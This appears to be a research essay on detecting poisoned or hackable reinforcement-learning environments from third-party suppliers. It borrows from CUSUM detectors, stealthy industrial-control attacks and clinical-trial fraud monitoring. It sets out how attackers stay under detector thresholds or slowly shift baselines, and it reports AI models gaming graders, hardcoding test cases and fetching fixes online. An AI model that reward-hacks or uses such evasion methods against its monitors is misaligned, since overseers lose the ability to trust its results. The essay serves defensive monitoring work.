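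Researchers in computer security have studied two ways to evade a detector. An attacker can imitate normal behaviour, or change behaviour so slowly that a detector that learns from recent data comes to treat the attack as normal.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes early cases of imitation. One detector learned which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) occur in normal use. Other researchers rewrote known attacks so that every sequence short enough for the detector to check also occurred in normal use, and the attacks still worked.

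An attacker who imitates normal behaviour can do less damage at a time, because they have to stay close to it. We can calculate how much less for a CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier.

### The most that a CUSUM can miss

Let $x_t$ be an environment's pass rate at step $t$ and $m_t$ the forecast for a sound environment. A simple CUSUM keeps the total

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - m_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

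and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is the excess that the detector tolerates at each step. Because $S_t$ is at least as large as the second term in the brackets,

$$x_t - m_t \le S_t - S_{t-1} + k$$

Adding this up over $n$ steps cancels every $S$ except the first and the last. If there has been no alarm, $S_n$ is at most $h$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - m_t) \le h + nk$$

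The bound holds for any pattern of rewards, including one that switches on and off. The detector limits the total undetected excess but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the limit grows with every step.

The likelihood-based CUSUM for pass counts has the same form once its score is divided by a constant. With 64 rollouts per step, a forecast of 30% and the earlier threshold of 9.2, the values in percentage points are:

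| Pass rate the detector is set for | Allowance $k$ | Threshold $h$ | Largest average excess over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.7 | 17 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 33 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 103 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Over a long run, the allowance matters far more than the threshold. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 26 points to $h$ in the bottom row, but this increase counts only once over the run. A Shewhart rule, which uses only the latest step, would need a limit about 21 points above the forecast for the same false-alarm rate. An attacker could stay just under that limit at every step.

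A high threshold can miss short bursts. The detector in the bottom row would miss a rise from 30% to 80% that lasted only two steps, while the one in the top row would catch it at the first step. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) similarly warns that stealthy attacks on power networks can be especially effective when strict limits on false alarms force the threshold up. Running both detectors would cover both cases.

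In practice, a supplier has less room than the bound implies, because it cannot control the sampling noise in the model's rollouts. Under a normal approximation, an average excess equal to the full 1.5-point allowance would trigger an alarm after about 360 steps, and half that excess would trigger one after about 4,000.

However, the laboratory can't make the allowance arbitrarily small, because it has to exceed the likely forecast error. The accuracy of the forecast therefore determines the minimum harm that the detector must tolerate.

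The bound also assumes that the laboratory acts on the first alarm. If a reviewer dismisses the alarm and the total restarts at zero, the attacker gains roughly another $h$. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at exactly the detector's normal false-alarm rate. A supplier's environments may therefore be unsound even if they trigger the usual number of alarms.

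### When the baseline follows the attack

The limit on harm disappears if the attacker can move the forecast. Suppose the laboratory updates its forecast a little after each step:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + a\,(x_t - m_t)$$

Over $n$ steps, the forecast moves by $a$ times the sum in the CUSUM bound, so it can rise by as much as $a(h+nk)$ without triggering an alarm. With $a$ at 1% and the values of $h$ and $k$ from the bottom row, the forecast can rise by up to 16 points in 1,000 steps and 46 in 3,000. The detector still limits the gap between the reward and the forecast, but both can keep rising together.

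In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this kind of baseline contamination on an anomaly detector for internet traffic. Their data recorded the traffic between every pair of the 12 main nodes in Abilene, a US research network, at five-minute intervals. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and flagged anything that fitted those patterns badly. Each week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's data, excluding whatever it had flagged.

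The simulated attacker wanted to flood one route with traffic. Beforehand, the attacker added smaller amounts of traffic to the same route, so that the detector would learn to treat large variations there as normal. The table shows the share of later floods that the detector missed:

| Preparation | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% more traffic, attacker sees only the local link | 28% |
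| One week, 10% more traffic, attacker sees the whole network and its future traffic | 38% |
| Three weeks, traffic growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic growing 15% a week | Over 70% |

The attacker would have had to add about 18% at once to reach 50% in a single week. The slow version worked even though the detector cleaned its training data, because the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic when growth was 5% a week or less.

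The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Real traffic changed so much that the detector often did badly from one week to the next, even without an attack. Reward curves are harder still because the laboratory wants them to rise.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector that used medians instead of variances. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that it missed about half as many floods as the original after one week of poisoning. When traffic grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, it missed fewer than 20%, while the original missed more than 50%. Faster growth eventually worked against the attacker because the robust detector began to reject more of the added traffic. On clean data, it was slightly worse than the original.

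### Rating a detector by the damage it allows

Engineers who protect factories and power grids also face adaptive attackers. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and always stays below the threshold. The detection rate is then zero for every detector, so it can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the expected time between false alarms on one axis and the most damage per unit of time that an undetected attack can do on the other. The better detector allows less damage at the same false-alarm rate.

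In their experiments in a small water-treatment plant, a detector with a simple linear model of the water's acidity caught every attack they first tried. But when they designed attacks to stay under its threshold, they could push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the equipment, in less than three minutes. When the detector used their most detailed nonlinear model, reaching that pH took more than five minutes.

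In another part of the plant, the attacker made a sensor understate the water level so that a tank would overflow. A test applied to each reading separately allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM with one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented large spills.

For training, the horizontal axis could be the expected number of steps between false alarms across all environments. The vertical axis could be the amount of unwanted behaviour in the finished model, such as how often a trigger works after training on the worst poison that raises no alarm. The excess reward $h+nk$ is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of harm, since Guo and colleagues implanted a backdoor without noticeably changing the average reward.

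A laboratory could estimate this by having a team design poisons against each detector setting, then training a model on each poison. Urbina and colleagues consider real operating data best for measuring false alarms and simulations best for measuring damage. The laboratory could likewise count false alarms in its production logs and measure damage on small models. The damage estimates would be optimistic, because a cleverer attacker might find a worse poison, and small models may not respond to poison as large ones do. For poisons that leave every score unchanged, the damage would be the same at every threshold.

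### What a supplier can know

Huang and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Suppliers can read about statistical methods in published papers too, so a laboratory should assume that a capable supplier knows roughly which tests the laboratory might run.

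The exact threshold, peer groups and task mix are easier to keep secret. A supplier knows its own tasks and graders, can test them on public models, and probably knows what pass rates its customers want. It also learns something from rejected tasks, repair requests and contract renewals. If the environment runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may see every rollout. But it normally has no reason to know what other suppliers' reward curves look like or when the laboratory will change the learning rate.

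This makes a supplier most like the attacker in the Abilene study who saw only the local link. That attacker did nearly as well as the one who saw the whole network: the detector missed 28% of the first attacker's floods and 38% of the second's. Keeping the training mix secret is worthwhile, but relying on it would be unwise.

A supplier also controls some parts of training more precisely than others. Urbina and colleagues found that a sensor is easier to attack than a pump or generator, because the attacker can set a sensor's readings exactly, while the machinery's effects are partly unpredictable. The grader resembles a sensor because it reports the result. The tasks are more like the machinery, because the supplier can't fully predict how they will influence the model. Often the same supplier writes both the grader and the tasks. In the industrial case, an attacker who controls all the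 sensors and machinery can make the readings match the forecast whatever the plant is doing.

### Defences and their costs

An attacker cannot shift a frozen forecast, but the forecast soon goes out of date as the model learns. The laboratory can instead update the forecast using only environments that it built or inspected itself. It must then pay for enough trusted tasks in every domain, and it may have none that resemble a specialist supplier's product. The model also learns at different speeds in different sound environments, so the allowance must cover that difference. Alternatively, the laboratory can keep all past data in the baseline. Huang and colleagues report that, for a detector that flags points far from the average, this makes the number of malicious points an attacker needs grow exponentially with the distance the average must move. However, such a baseline adapts more and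 more slowly to legitimate changes.

Over 1,000 steps with 64 independent rollouts each, the standard error of an average pass rate of 30% is only 0.18 points. A comparison with the forecast over the whole period could therefore detect a 1-point excess that is too small to detect in any single step. However, more data does not remove errors in the forecast, and the model may have trained on the poison for weeks before the alarm, so the laboratory would have to discard more training than after an early alarm.

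Running tests that measure different properties also helps. In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), a simulated attack on a vehicle's speed sensor left the CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged, but a second test detected it by checking whether errors fell above and below the forecast at random. Each extra test adds false alarms unless the laboratory raises the thresholds of the others.

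**Random inspections.** A supplier may know that inspections happen without knowing which environments the laboratory will choose. Suppose that each week reviewers read rollouts from 100 environments chosen at random from 5,000. Over 26 weeks, any one environment has a 41% chance of being inspected at least once. If a supplier has poisoned ten environments, the chance that reviewers inspect at least one of them is 99.5%. If reviewers recognise the poison in half of their inspections of poisoned environments, they still have a 93% chance of finding it at least once. These figures assume independent draws and judgements. If the poison depends on a rare trigger, the rollouts that reviewers read may not contain the trigger, and their chance of recognising the poison could be close to zero.

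Less evidence supports randomising the detector itself. Huang and colleagues cite a spam-filtering experiment in which combining several randomly constructed classifiers made evasion harder, but they knew of no proof that randomisation forces an attacker to make more attempts.

**Caps on a supplier's share.** A laboratory can limit how much each supplier contributes to the model update, whether or not an alarm has gone off. If it clips each supplier's gradient contribution to length at most $c$ at each step, no supplier can shift the summed gradients by more than $nc$ over $n$ steps. This requires a separate gradient for each supplier, which takes much less compute than a separate gradient for each environment. As with centred clipping, rare skills would take longer to learn.

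Capping purchases from each supplier would be difficult in such a concentrated market. If a laboratory's purchases mirror the market, four companies provide more than 75% of its environments. A 10% cap per supplier would limit those four to 40%, and the laboratory would have to get the other 60% from its own teams or from companies that now provide less than 25%. The cap would also fail if one owner sold through several companies, or if an intruder altered several suppliers' products.

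Caps work best against a fault that needs a large share of the training data. A supplier could stay far below any practical cap and still provide the 200 tasks that Guo and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

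## Field evidence from clinical trials: monitoring many sites from the centre

Clinical trials have long used statistics to monitor data from many sources. Dozens or hundreds of hospitals, called sites, treat patients and send their results to one sponsor, usually a drug company. Most errors in the data are accidental, but staff at a few sites invent measurements or whole patients.

Sponsors traditionally send people to each site to compare the submitted data with the hospital's records. In large international trials, these visits can take up to 30% of the budget, as Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012) report in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*. The comparison catches copying mistakes but misses a made-up blood pressure reading if the hospital's record contains the same number.

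Site visits can fail to confirm suspected fraud, as happened in the second European Stroke Prevention Study, which tested aspirin and dipyridamole in about 7,000 patients. Its organisers suspected fraud at a site with 438 patients, but neither intensive monitoring nor an outside audit could establish whether it had occurred. Blood samples eventually settled the question, because drug concentrations at that site differed from those at the other 59 and were incompatible with the treatment plan.

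In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, an analyst searched the same trial's data without knowing where the fraud was. The analysis flagged five sites and ranked the fraudulent one second. According to de Viron, Trotta and colleagues at CluePoints, a company that sells monitoring software, the site would have stood out by May 1991, when it had reported a quarter of its data. The trial's staff became suspicious 13 months later and confirmed the fraud in June 1993.

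Central checks can also find more ordinary problems. Venet and colleagues cite a review of 268 problems found during site visits in a large HIV trial in Africa. Of these, 28% were already apparent from the central database, another 67% could have been found through further central checks, and only 5% required a visit.

### Testing every variable at every site

Central statistical monitoring compares the data from each site with those from all the others. This is possible because every site follows the same written plan, called the protocol, and fills in the same forms. Venet and colleagues test every variable on those forms, including minor ones, because staff may take less care over data they consider unimportant.

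For each variable, the software might test the mean, the variance, the share of missing values or the days of the week when visits took place. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs one to eight tests per variable and typically produces at least 500 p-values for each site.

Patients at one site may be older or taller than average for innocent reasons. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, allow for this with a mixed-effects model, which has the same structure as the hierarchical model for suppliers. If the true averages of sound sites have a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and patients at the same site have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, the average of $N_i$ patients at a sound site has a standard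 deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2/N_i}$$

In one trial, patients' heights had a mean of 171 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.55 cm between sites ($\sigma_c$) and 9.48 cm within sites ($\sigma_r$). At the 5% level, the test flags a site with 10 patients if its mean height differs from the overall mean by more than 9.1 cm. The threshold falls to 7.2 cm for a site with 100 patients, and would be 7.0 cm for a site with unlimited patients.

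Masking defeats this method if too many sites have the same fault. Suppose a share $w$ of sites has the same very large error $\delta$. These sites are $(1-w)\delta$ from the overall mean, but they also raise the standard deviation between sites to about $\delta\sqrt{w(1-w)}$. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}$$

which doesn't depend on the size of the error. It falls below 1.96, the threshold for the 5% level, once $w$ exceeds 20.65%, the breaking point that Desmet and colleagues found numerically. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the breaking point is only 10%. Anthropic flagged more than that share of its environments during its April freeze, so this could matter in practice, though faults that differ in size or direction would hide one another less effectively.

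In simulations by Desmet and colleagues, a robust method using the median and the median absolute deviation detected far more faulty sites than the ordinary method when 30% of sites were faulty. When 2% were faulty, it detected hardly any more and wrongly flagged more sound sites. Desmet and colleagues kept the ordinary method because they expected few faulty sites. A laboratory that has not yet cleaned up its environments should probably choose the robust method.

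### One score per site

Nobody can review 500 p-values for each of 200 sites, so the software combines them. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of 24 papers, give a simplified formula for the combination, a weighted geometric mean:

$$G_i = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the p-value of test $j$ at site $i$. Tests that largely repeat one another get smaller weights $w_j$. The software then uses resampling to find $P_i$, the chance of a result this extreme at a sound site, and reports $-\log_{10} P_i$ as the site's data inconsistency score. A score of 1.3 corresponds to a 5% chance.

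Suppose a site has four equally weighted tests with p-values of 0.5, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Their geometric mean is 0.045. If the tests were independent, a sound site would have a mean this low only 0.16% of the time, so the score would be 2.8. A site with p-values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would score 0.2.

The combined score, like a supplier's pooled score, can hide one severe anomaly. With 500 independent, equally weighted tests, a single p-value of one in a million shifts the sum of the logarithms by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The system de Viron and colleagues describe therefore also raises signals for individual tests.

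### Signs of invented data

People who invent data usually get the averages roughly right. They find it much harder to reproduce the natural variation between patients and between visits, as CluePoints staff explain in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. In one eye-disease trial described by Venet and colleagues, a patient's recorded blood pressure was 130/80 at six consecutive measurements and 120/80 at the next three, with a breathing rate of 16 every time. Each number was plausible, but the readings varied so little that staff had probably copied them from one visit to the next.

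Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues (2014), in *Central site monitoring*, checked the last digits of measurements and whether patients always came on exactly the planned day. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, checked for visits on weekends and holidays. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* estimates the length of each visit from how long the electronic form was open.

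Each of these signs has a rough equivalent in a reward log, provided the laboratory records more than the reward:

| Sign in a trial | Equivalent in a reward log |
|---|---|
| Too little variation between visits | Pass counts that vary less than chance allows, or the same partial score for very different answers |
| Too many readings ending in 0 or 5 | A grader that uses only a few of its possible scores |
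| Measurements that lack their usual correlation | Overall rewards unrelated to the number of test cases passed |
| Visits on holidays, or too short to be real | Grading that finishes faster than the tests could run |
| Too many or too few missing values | Crashes and timeouts that are unusually common, or never appear |

For example, suppose a task has a true pass rate of 50% and the model makes 16 attempts each time it comes up. The number of passes should be between 7 and 9 about 55% of the time. The chance of it staying in that range 20 times in a row is about 1 in 180,000. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a grader that compares the attempts and passes the better half.

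Another useful sign is a cluster of scores just on the passing side of a cutoff. In a psychiatric trial, patients needed a score below 20 to qualify. The researchers had expected about half to qualify, but two thirds did. The distribution showed that investigators tended to report lower scores just before the decision on whether a patient qualified. Comparing sites could miss this if investigators at every site did it. A laboratory could look for a similar cluster just above a grader's pass mark, though a model that learns to do the minimum without cheating would produce one too.

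### Tests on known fabrication

Realistic tests are rare because few frauds are discovered. Fronc and colleagues list 13 studies of established methods, and only three used unaltered data from real trials with known fraud.

In *Central statistical monitoring* (2013), Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues studied a trial in which 9 of 109 sites had fabricated data. They built five risk scores, each combining three of 52 possible warning signs. Each score had an area under the curve between 0.90 and 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen fraudulent site would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one at least 90% of the time.

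The signs were chosen using the same nine fraudulent sites, so these figures are probably optimistic. High scores were still rare in a second trial with no fabrication, which is good evidence that false alarms are uncommon but doesn't show that the scores would detect a new fraud.

Other researchers have tested their methods by planting false data. Kirkwood and Hackshaw tried their checks on three trials, including one to which they had added errors and fake patients. Lindblad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by O'Kelly, in which three doctors invented data for 3 of 18 sites. The analysis detected one of those three sites and wrongly flagged one site with genuine data.

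The industry group TransCelerate BioPharma ran a larger experiment using a lung-disease trial with 178 sites. Medical experts planted fabricated data for 43 patients at seven sites. A team of clinicians, statisticians and data managers devised a rule for flagging sites after reviewing the test results, so the rule might do worse on new data. Across all 178 sites, the better of the rule's two versions flagged 45, including six of the seven with fabricated data. In a smaller version of the trial, the rule found only three of the seven.

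In a test with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lindblad and colleagues analysed 413 sites from four applications for drug approval without knowing which sites the agency had inspected or what it had found. They gave their highest level of concern to five of the six sites where inspectors had found serious problems. The sixth had poor records of drug supplies, which weren't in the data.

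The table compares four of these tests with a case from Desmet and colleagues, in which 12 sites in one country used badly calibrated thermometers:

| Test | Faulty sites found | Other sites flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometers | 10 of 12 | 2 of 206 | 83% |
| FDA inspections, highest concern | 5 of 6 | 1 of 15 | 83% |
| O'Kelly | 1 of 3 | 1 of 15 | 50% |
| TransCelerate, smaller trial | 3 of 7 | 8 of about 51 | 27% |
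| TransCelerate, all sites | 6 of 7 | 39 of 171 | 13% |

The thermometer fault was easier to find because it affected every patient in the same direction. TransCelerate's result is worse but could still be useful. Choosing 45 sites at random would have found about two of the seven fraudulent ones, and the rule found about three times as many.

The FDA row covers only the 21 sites that inspectors had visited, which they had not chosen at random. Its result also depends on counting only the highest level of concern. Lindblad and colleagues had at least some concern about 13 of the 15 sites with any problem and five of the six with none, so the analysis barely distinguished the two groups at that lower threshold.

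This test also relied more on people than on an automatic score. Most sites had fewer than 10 patients, so the analysts decided formal tests were unlikely to work and mainly compared graphs by eye. A laboratory with many small environments may have to compare its reward curves the same way.

### Whether flagged sites improve

De Viron and colleagues followed 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials that used CluePoints software. By the time staff had closed all the signals at a site, its inconsistency score had improved in 83% of cases. The improvement rate was also 83% in an earlier study from the same company, *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2022), which covered 212 trials that used a few predefined risk indicators.

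Much of this improvement would have happened anyway. A site with an unusually high score at one moment tends to have a lower one later, by chance. In two older trials without central monitoring, 56% of the sites that would have been flagged improved by the end. The monitored trials' rate was 27 percentage points higher, but the comparison covers only 43 sites and wasn't randomised. Staff in the monitored trials could also close a signal when the data looked better, whereas the older trials had a fixed end point.

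A score can also fall without the data improving. If a laboratory judged repairs by whether the alarm stopped, a supplier could stop the alarm by adjusting an environment's pass rate without fixing the grader.

*Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence because the researchers judged sites by visiting them. A senior monitor went to 12 high-scoring sites and nine comparison sites, including low-scoring ones that local staff considered potentially problematic. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and two of the nine others. Most of the problems were minor and suggested sloppy practice. The study is small, but it suggests that the scores were a better guide than local suspicion.

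### From a signal to a recorded decision

In the system that de Viron and colleagues describe, the trial team first reviews a statistical signal and either closes it or opens it for follow-up. Follow-up may mean asking the site for an explanation, checking its equipment or retraining its staff. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the sponsor can send a monitor who already knows which data look odd. Applied Clinical Trials' *The Basics of Clinical Trial Centralized Monitoring* recommends that regular reports record why the values were unusual and what the team did about them.

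One site in a stomach and bowel disease trial produced 19 signals. The team closed 15 immediately, because the site had unusually ill patients and its country had different protocol requirements. It investigated the other four, which concerned missing data and unreported side effects. The site then supplied the missing data and reported more side effects, but its overall score still rose from 1.6 to 3.3. The decisions to close 15 signals and investigate four both seem right, but the team could not have made them from the score alone.

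Regulators now expect sponsors to have a process of this kind. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the international standard for running trials, the main part of which took effect in the EU in July 2025. Under this standard, sponsors should match their oversight to the risks, set acceptable ranges in advance where relevant, and follow up problems promptly. They should judge each risk by its likelihood, its impact and how easily they could detect the harm. They remain responsible for work they hand to contractors and must also oversee subcontractors.

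The guideline does not require central statistical monitoring. In the wording that IntuitionLabs (2026) quotes, monitoring "may include" both site monitoring and centralised monitoring.

A laboratory could use similar steps:

1. Check whether a change in the task mix or training settings explains the signal.
2. Ask the person responsible for the environment for an explanation.
3. Read the rollouts behind the signal and run the grader again.
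4. Keep, repair or remove the environment, and record the reason and who decided.

The record matters because reviewers can be wrong, as when Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags. A second person can check a written reason, and the laboratory can reopen old decisions if the same supplier causes trouble again. But the laboratory should be careful about sending the supplier details of a signal, since these would help a malicious supplier learn how the detector works.

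Laboratories also have to act faster than trial teams, which typically review their data weekly or monthly, because a model can learn a cheat within days. But a laboratory can remove an environment from training while it investigates, with little harm if the environment turns out to be sound. A sponsor can't suspend a hospital as easily when patients there are in the middle of treatment.

### How environments differ from hospitals

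Hospitals in a trial give the same treatments to similar patients, so large differences between them need an explanation. But reinforcement learning environments are supposed to differ, so their $\sigma_c$ is large and only big faults stand out.

*Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial* notes that sites can differ because of their patient populations. It excludes sites with fewer than five patients from its data quality reports because they have too little data to judge.

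A laboratory could reduce the problem by testing variables that should be similar even when the tasks differ. A coding environment and a spreadsheet environment may have very different pass rates, but the grader in both should read the answer before returning a result. Unlike a trial sponsor, a laboratory can also collect more data on demand by running a task another thousand times or grading the same answer twice.

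Trials have another check that a reward log lacks. Sponsors assign patients to treatments at random, so they know roughly what proportion of patients at each site should receive each treatment, without comparing sites. In one trial, two patients in three should have received treatment A, but nine in a row at one site received treatment B. The chance of this for any particular nine patients is about 1 in 20,000. FDA inspectors found that the site had not followed the rules for keeping treatments secret.

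The most important difference is that a poisoned environment can produce harmful rewards without anyone making up numbers. Many of the signs that expose a dishonest trial site exist because a person invented the data. In a poisoned environment, the model actually attempts the tasks and the grader applies a harmful rule to the results, so the rewards vary as naturally as in a sound environment. Tests for low variance or overused digits would find broken software and fixed scores, but probably not this kind of poisoning.

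People who falsify trial data are also seldom experts in avoiding detection. In the known cases they were mostly hospital staff, and in the planted tests they were doctors, not statisticians who had studied the detector. An attacker who writes software could easily add realistic noise to a score. The known cases may also be the clumsier ones, because a fraud that fooled everyone would never appear in a validation study. Detection rates from trials are therefore a reasonable guide to the chance of catching careless suppliers, but they probably overstate the chance of catching a skilled attacker.

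## Telling deliberate poisoning from ordinary reward hacking

When an alarm leads reviewers to a real fault, they still don't know whether someone put it there on purpose. Accidental faults are probably far more common than deliberate ones.

In the earlier example, 10 of 5,000 environments are poisoned. Suppose that about 500 others are defective by accident, close to the share that Anthropic flagged. If the detector catches 80% of both kinds of fault and still flags 1% of sound environments, it raises 400 alarms for accidental defects, 8 for poisoned environments and 45 for sound ones. Only 8 of the 453 alarms, or 1.8%, are for poisoned environments.

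Weeding out the 45 false alarms barely helps, since 8 of the remaining 408 is still only 2%. The detector is equally sensitive to both kinds of fault, so an alarm leaves the odds of poisoning against accident at 1 to 50. Further evidence $E$ changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid E)}{P(\text{accidental}\mid E)} = \frac{1}{50}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(E\mid\text{accidental})}$$

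The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table shows how large it has to be, and how rare a sign must be among accidental faults if 80% of poisoned environments have it:

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of poisoning | Share of accidental faults with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 17% | 8% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 450 | 90% | 0.18% |
| 4,950 | 99% | 0.016% |

A laboratory would struggle to show that a sign is this rare. If it checked 400 accidental faults and none had the sign, the sign could still occur in up to 0.75% of such faults, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the likelihood ratio is about 107 and the probability of poisoning is 68%.

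The starting odds of deliberate poisoning may be even lower. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks and succeeded on 22%. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested 49 coding tasks and found that 22% accepted a wrong solution from one attacking model and 58% from a stronger one. Models in ordinary training won't find all these flaws. But if training exposed an accidental fault in 2,000 of the 5,000 environments, the odds would be 1 to 200. The figure of 10 poisoned environments is only a guess.

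Asking a language model whether a fault looks malicious may provide little evidence. Rajan cites a study in which a model judge identified malicious code changes with 55.4% accuracy. If the judge were equally accurate on malicious and harmless changes, a verdict of "malicious" would have a likelihood ratio of 1.24 and raise the probability of malice from 2% to about 2.5%.

### Rewards for a specific behaviour

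An accidental flaw usually rewards whatever takes the least effort. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, describes an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. A poisoned grader might instead require extra work that helps only the attacker, such as copying a password file while filling in an expense report.

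Harmful behaviour in a passing answer does not by itself show deliberate poisoning. Rajan examined solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of two coding models. One solution removed security checks from a login system, and another sent a cookie to every subdomain when the setting was meant to prevent that. Both look like what an attacker would want, but the tests may not have checked for them. A reviewer can restore the security checks and grade the answer again. If the score stays the same, the grader does not detect the harm, but if it drops, the grader is rewarding the harm, which is much harder to explain as an oversight.

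Even then there may be an innocent reason. A company that builds environments around its own product will reward the use of that product. Some researchers also plant flaws openly, to measure cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes environments with built-in cheats, such as a hidden solution file, so that software can record whenever a model uses one. If a laboratory trained on such an environment by mistake, its reviewers would find a flaw that someone had planted on purpose but without malice.

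This sign is strongest when the behaviour takes effort, has no use in the task and benefits somebody in particular.

### The same flaw in unrelated environments

Faults in one supplier's environments are rarely independent. Suppose a flaw appears in 1% of environments generally, but in 5 of one supplier's 50. If the faults were independent, the chance of at least five would be about 1 in 7,000. But if the supplier copied one grader template into all five environments, the faults come from a single mistake and that probability doesn't apply.

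Some flaws are common even among suppliers that share no code. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 of 147 environments leaked some form of the reference answer to the model, mostly through feedback, error messages or data attached to tool results. Several open coding collections also left the correct solution in their Git history. *Maco-RL* (2026), another report on training agents, describes the same Git leak and finished code left in build folders. Finding this kind of leak throughout one supplier's environments is therefore almost no evidence that the supplier planted it.

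Environments written by language models can share a flaw without sharing any code, because the same model may repeat a mistake. Models do make mistakes when they write tests. When Rajan had a model write tests to repair weak graders, 62% of them rejected the correct solution. A model that learned to cheat in its own training might also write graders that accept the same cheats, or reference solutions that use them.

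The history of the code is more informative than the number of affected environments. If every copy of the flaw came from one template or one prompt, the likely cause is a single mistake. If different people wrote the graders separately and each contains the same odd exception, an innocent explanation is much harder to find.

### Unusual inputs, updates and reference solutions

Ordinary cheating often produces flaws that appear only with an unusual input, which makes them resemble backdoor triggers. One of Rajan's attacking models wrote code that applied a security setting only for the exact file names used in the test. In the training data, another solution recognised the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. A model like this could leave similar special cases in a grader it wrote.

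Graders also fail in conditions their authors didn't foresee. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, the tool meant to isolate submissions couldn't start, so the grader silently ran them with full access to the system.

Changing the input can help to distinguish deliberate poisoning from ordinary reward hacking. A bug that appears with any very long file name probably has a technical cause. A technical cause is unlikely if the bug appears only with one company's name, although the bug could be left over from debugging. The case for poisoning is stronger if the rewarded behaviour also benefits that company.

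The timing of a change is weaker evidence. An attacker might submit a clean environment for review and poison it in a later update, but updates also introduce accidental bugs. Suppose a supplier updates an environment every 500 steps, and reviewers treat any jump in the 50 steps after an update as suspicious. One jump in ten would fall in that window by chance, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10.

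Repairs can cause jumps too. After the *Avalon-M1* developers removed later Git history from one collection, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A change the supplier didn't disclose is more suspicious than one that was merely badly timed, but it may also reflect poor record-keeping.

A reference solution that exploits the flaw shows that the supplier knew about it only if a person wrote the solution or read it carefully. A model may have written the solution, and the supplier may have kept it because it passed the tests. A program may also have generated the tests from a faulty solution, so that they require the same mistake. Reference solutions can also be wrong in smaller ways. In 15 of Rajan's cases, the reference followed the task description less closely than the solution in the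 training data did.

Reviewers can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent among poisoned faults and also among accidental ones. If the probability of poisoning starts at 2%, one sign with a ratio of 10 raises it to 17%, and a second independent sign with the same ratio raises it to 67%. If both signs come from the same copied template, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17%.

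### Whether intent has to be settled

One view is that the laboratory shouldn't spend time working out whether a flaw was deliberate, because it has to remove or repair the environment either way. Accidental flaws can also do serious harm. For example, a model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments became misaligned. Suppliers may also be more willing to report their mistakes if a fault doesn't lead to an accusation.

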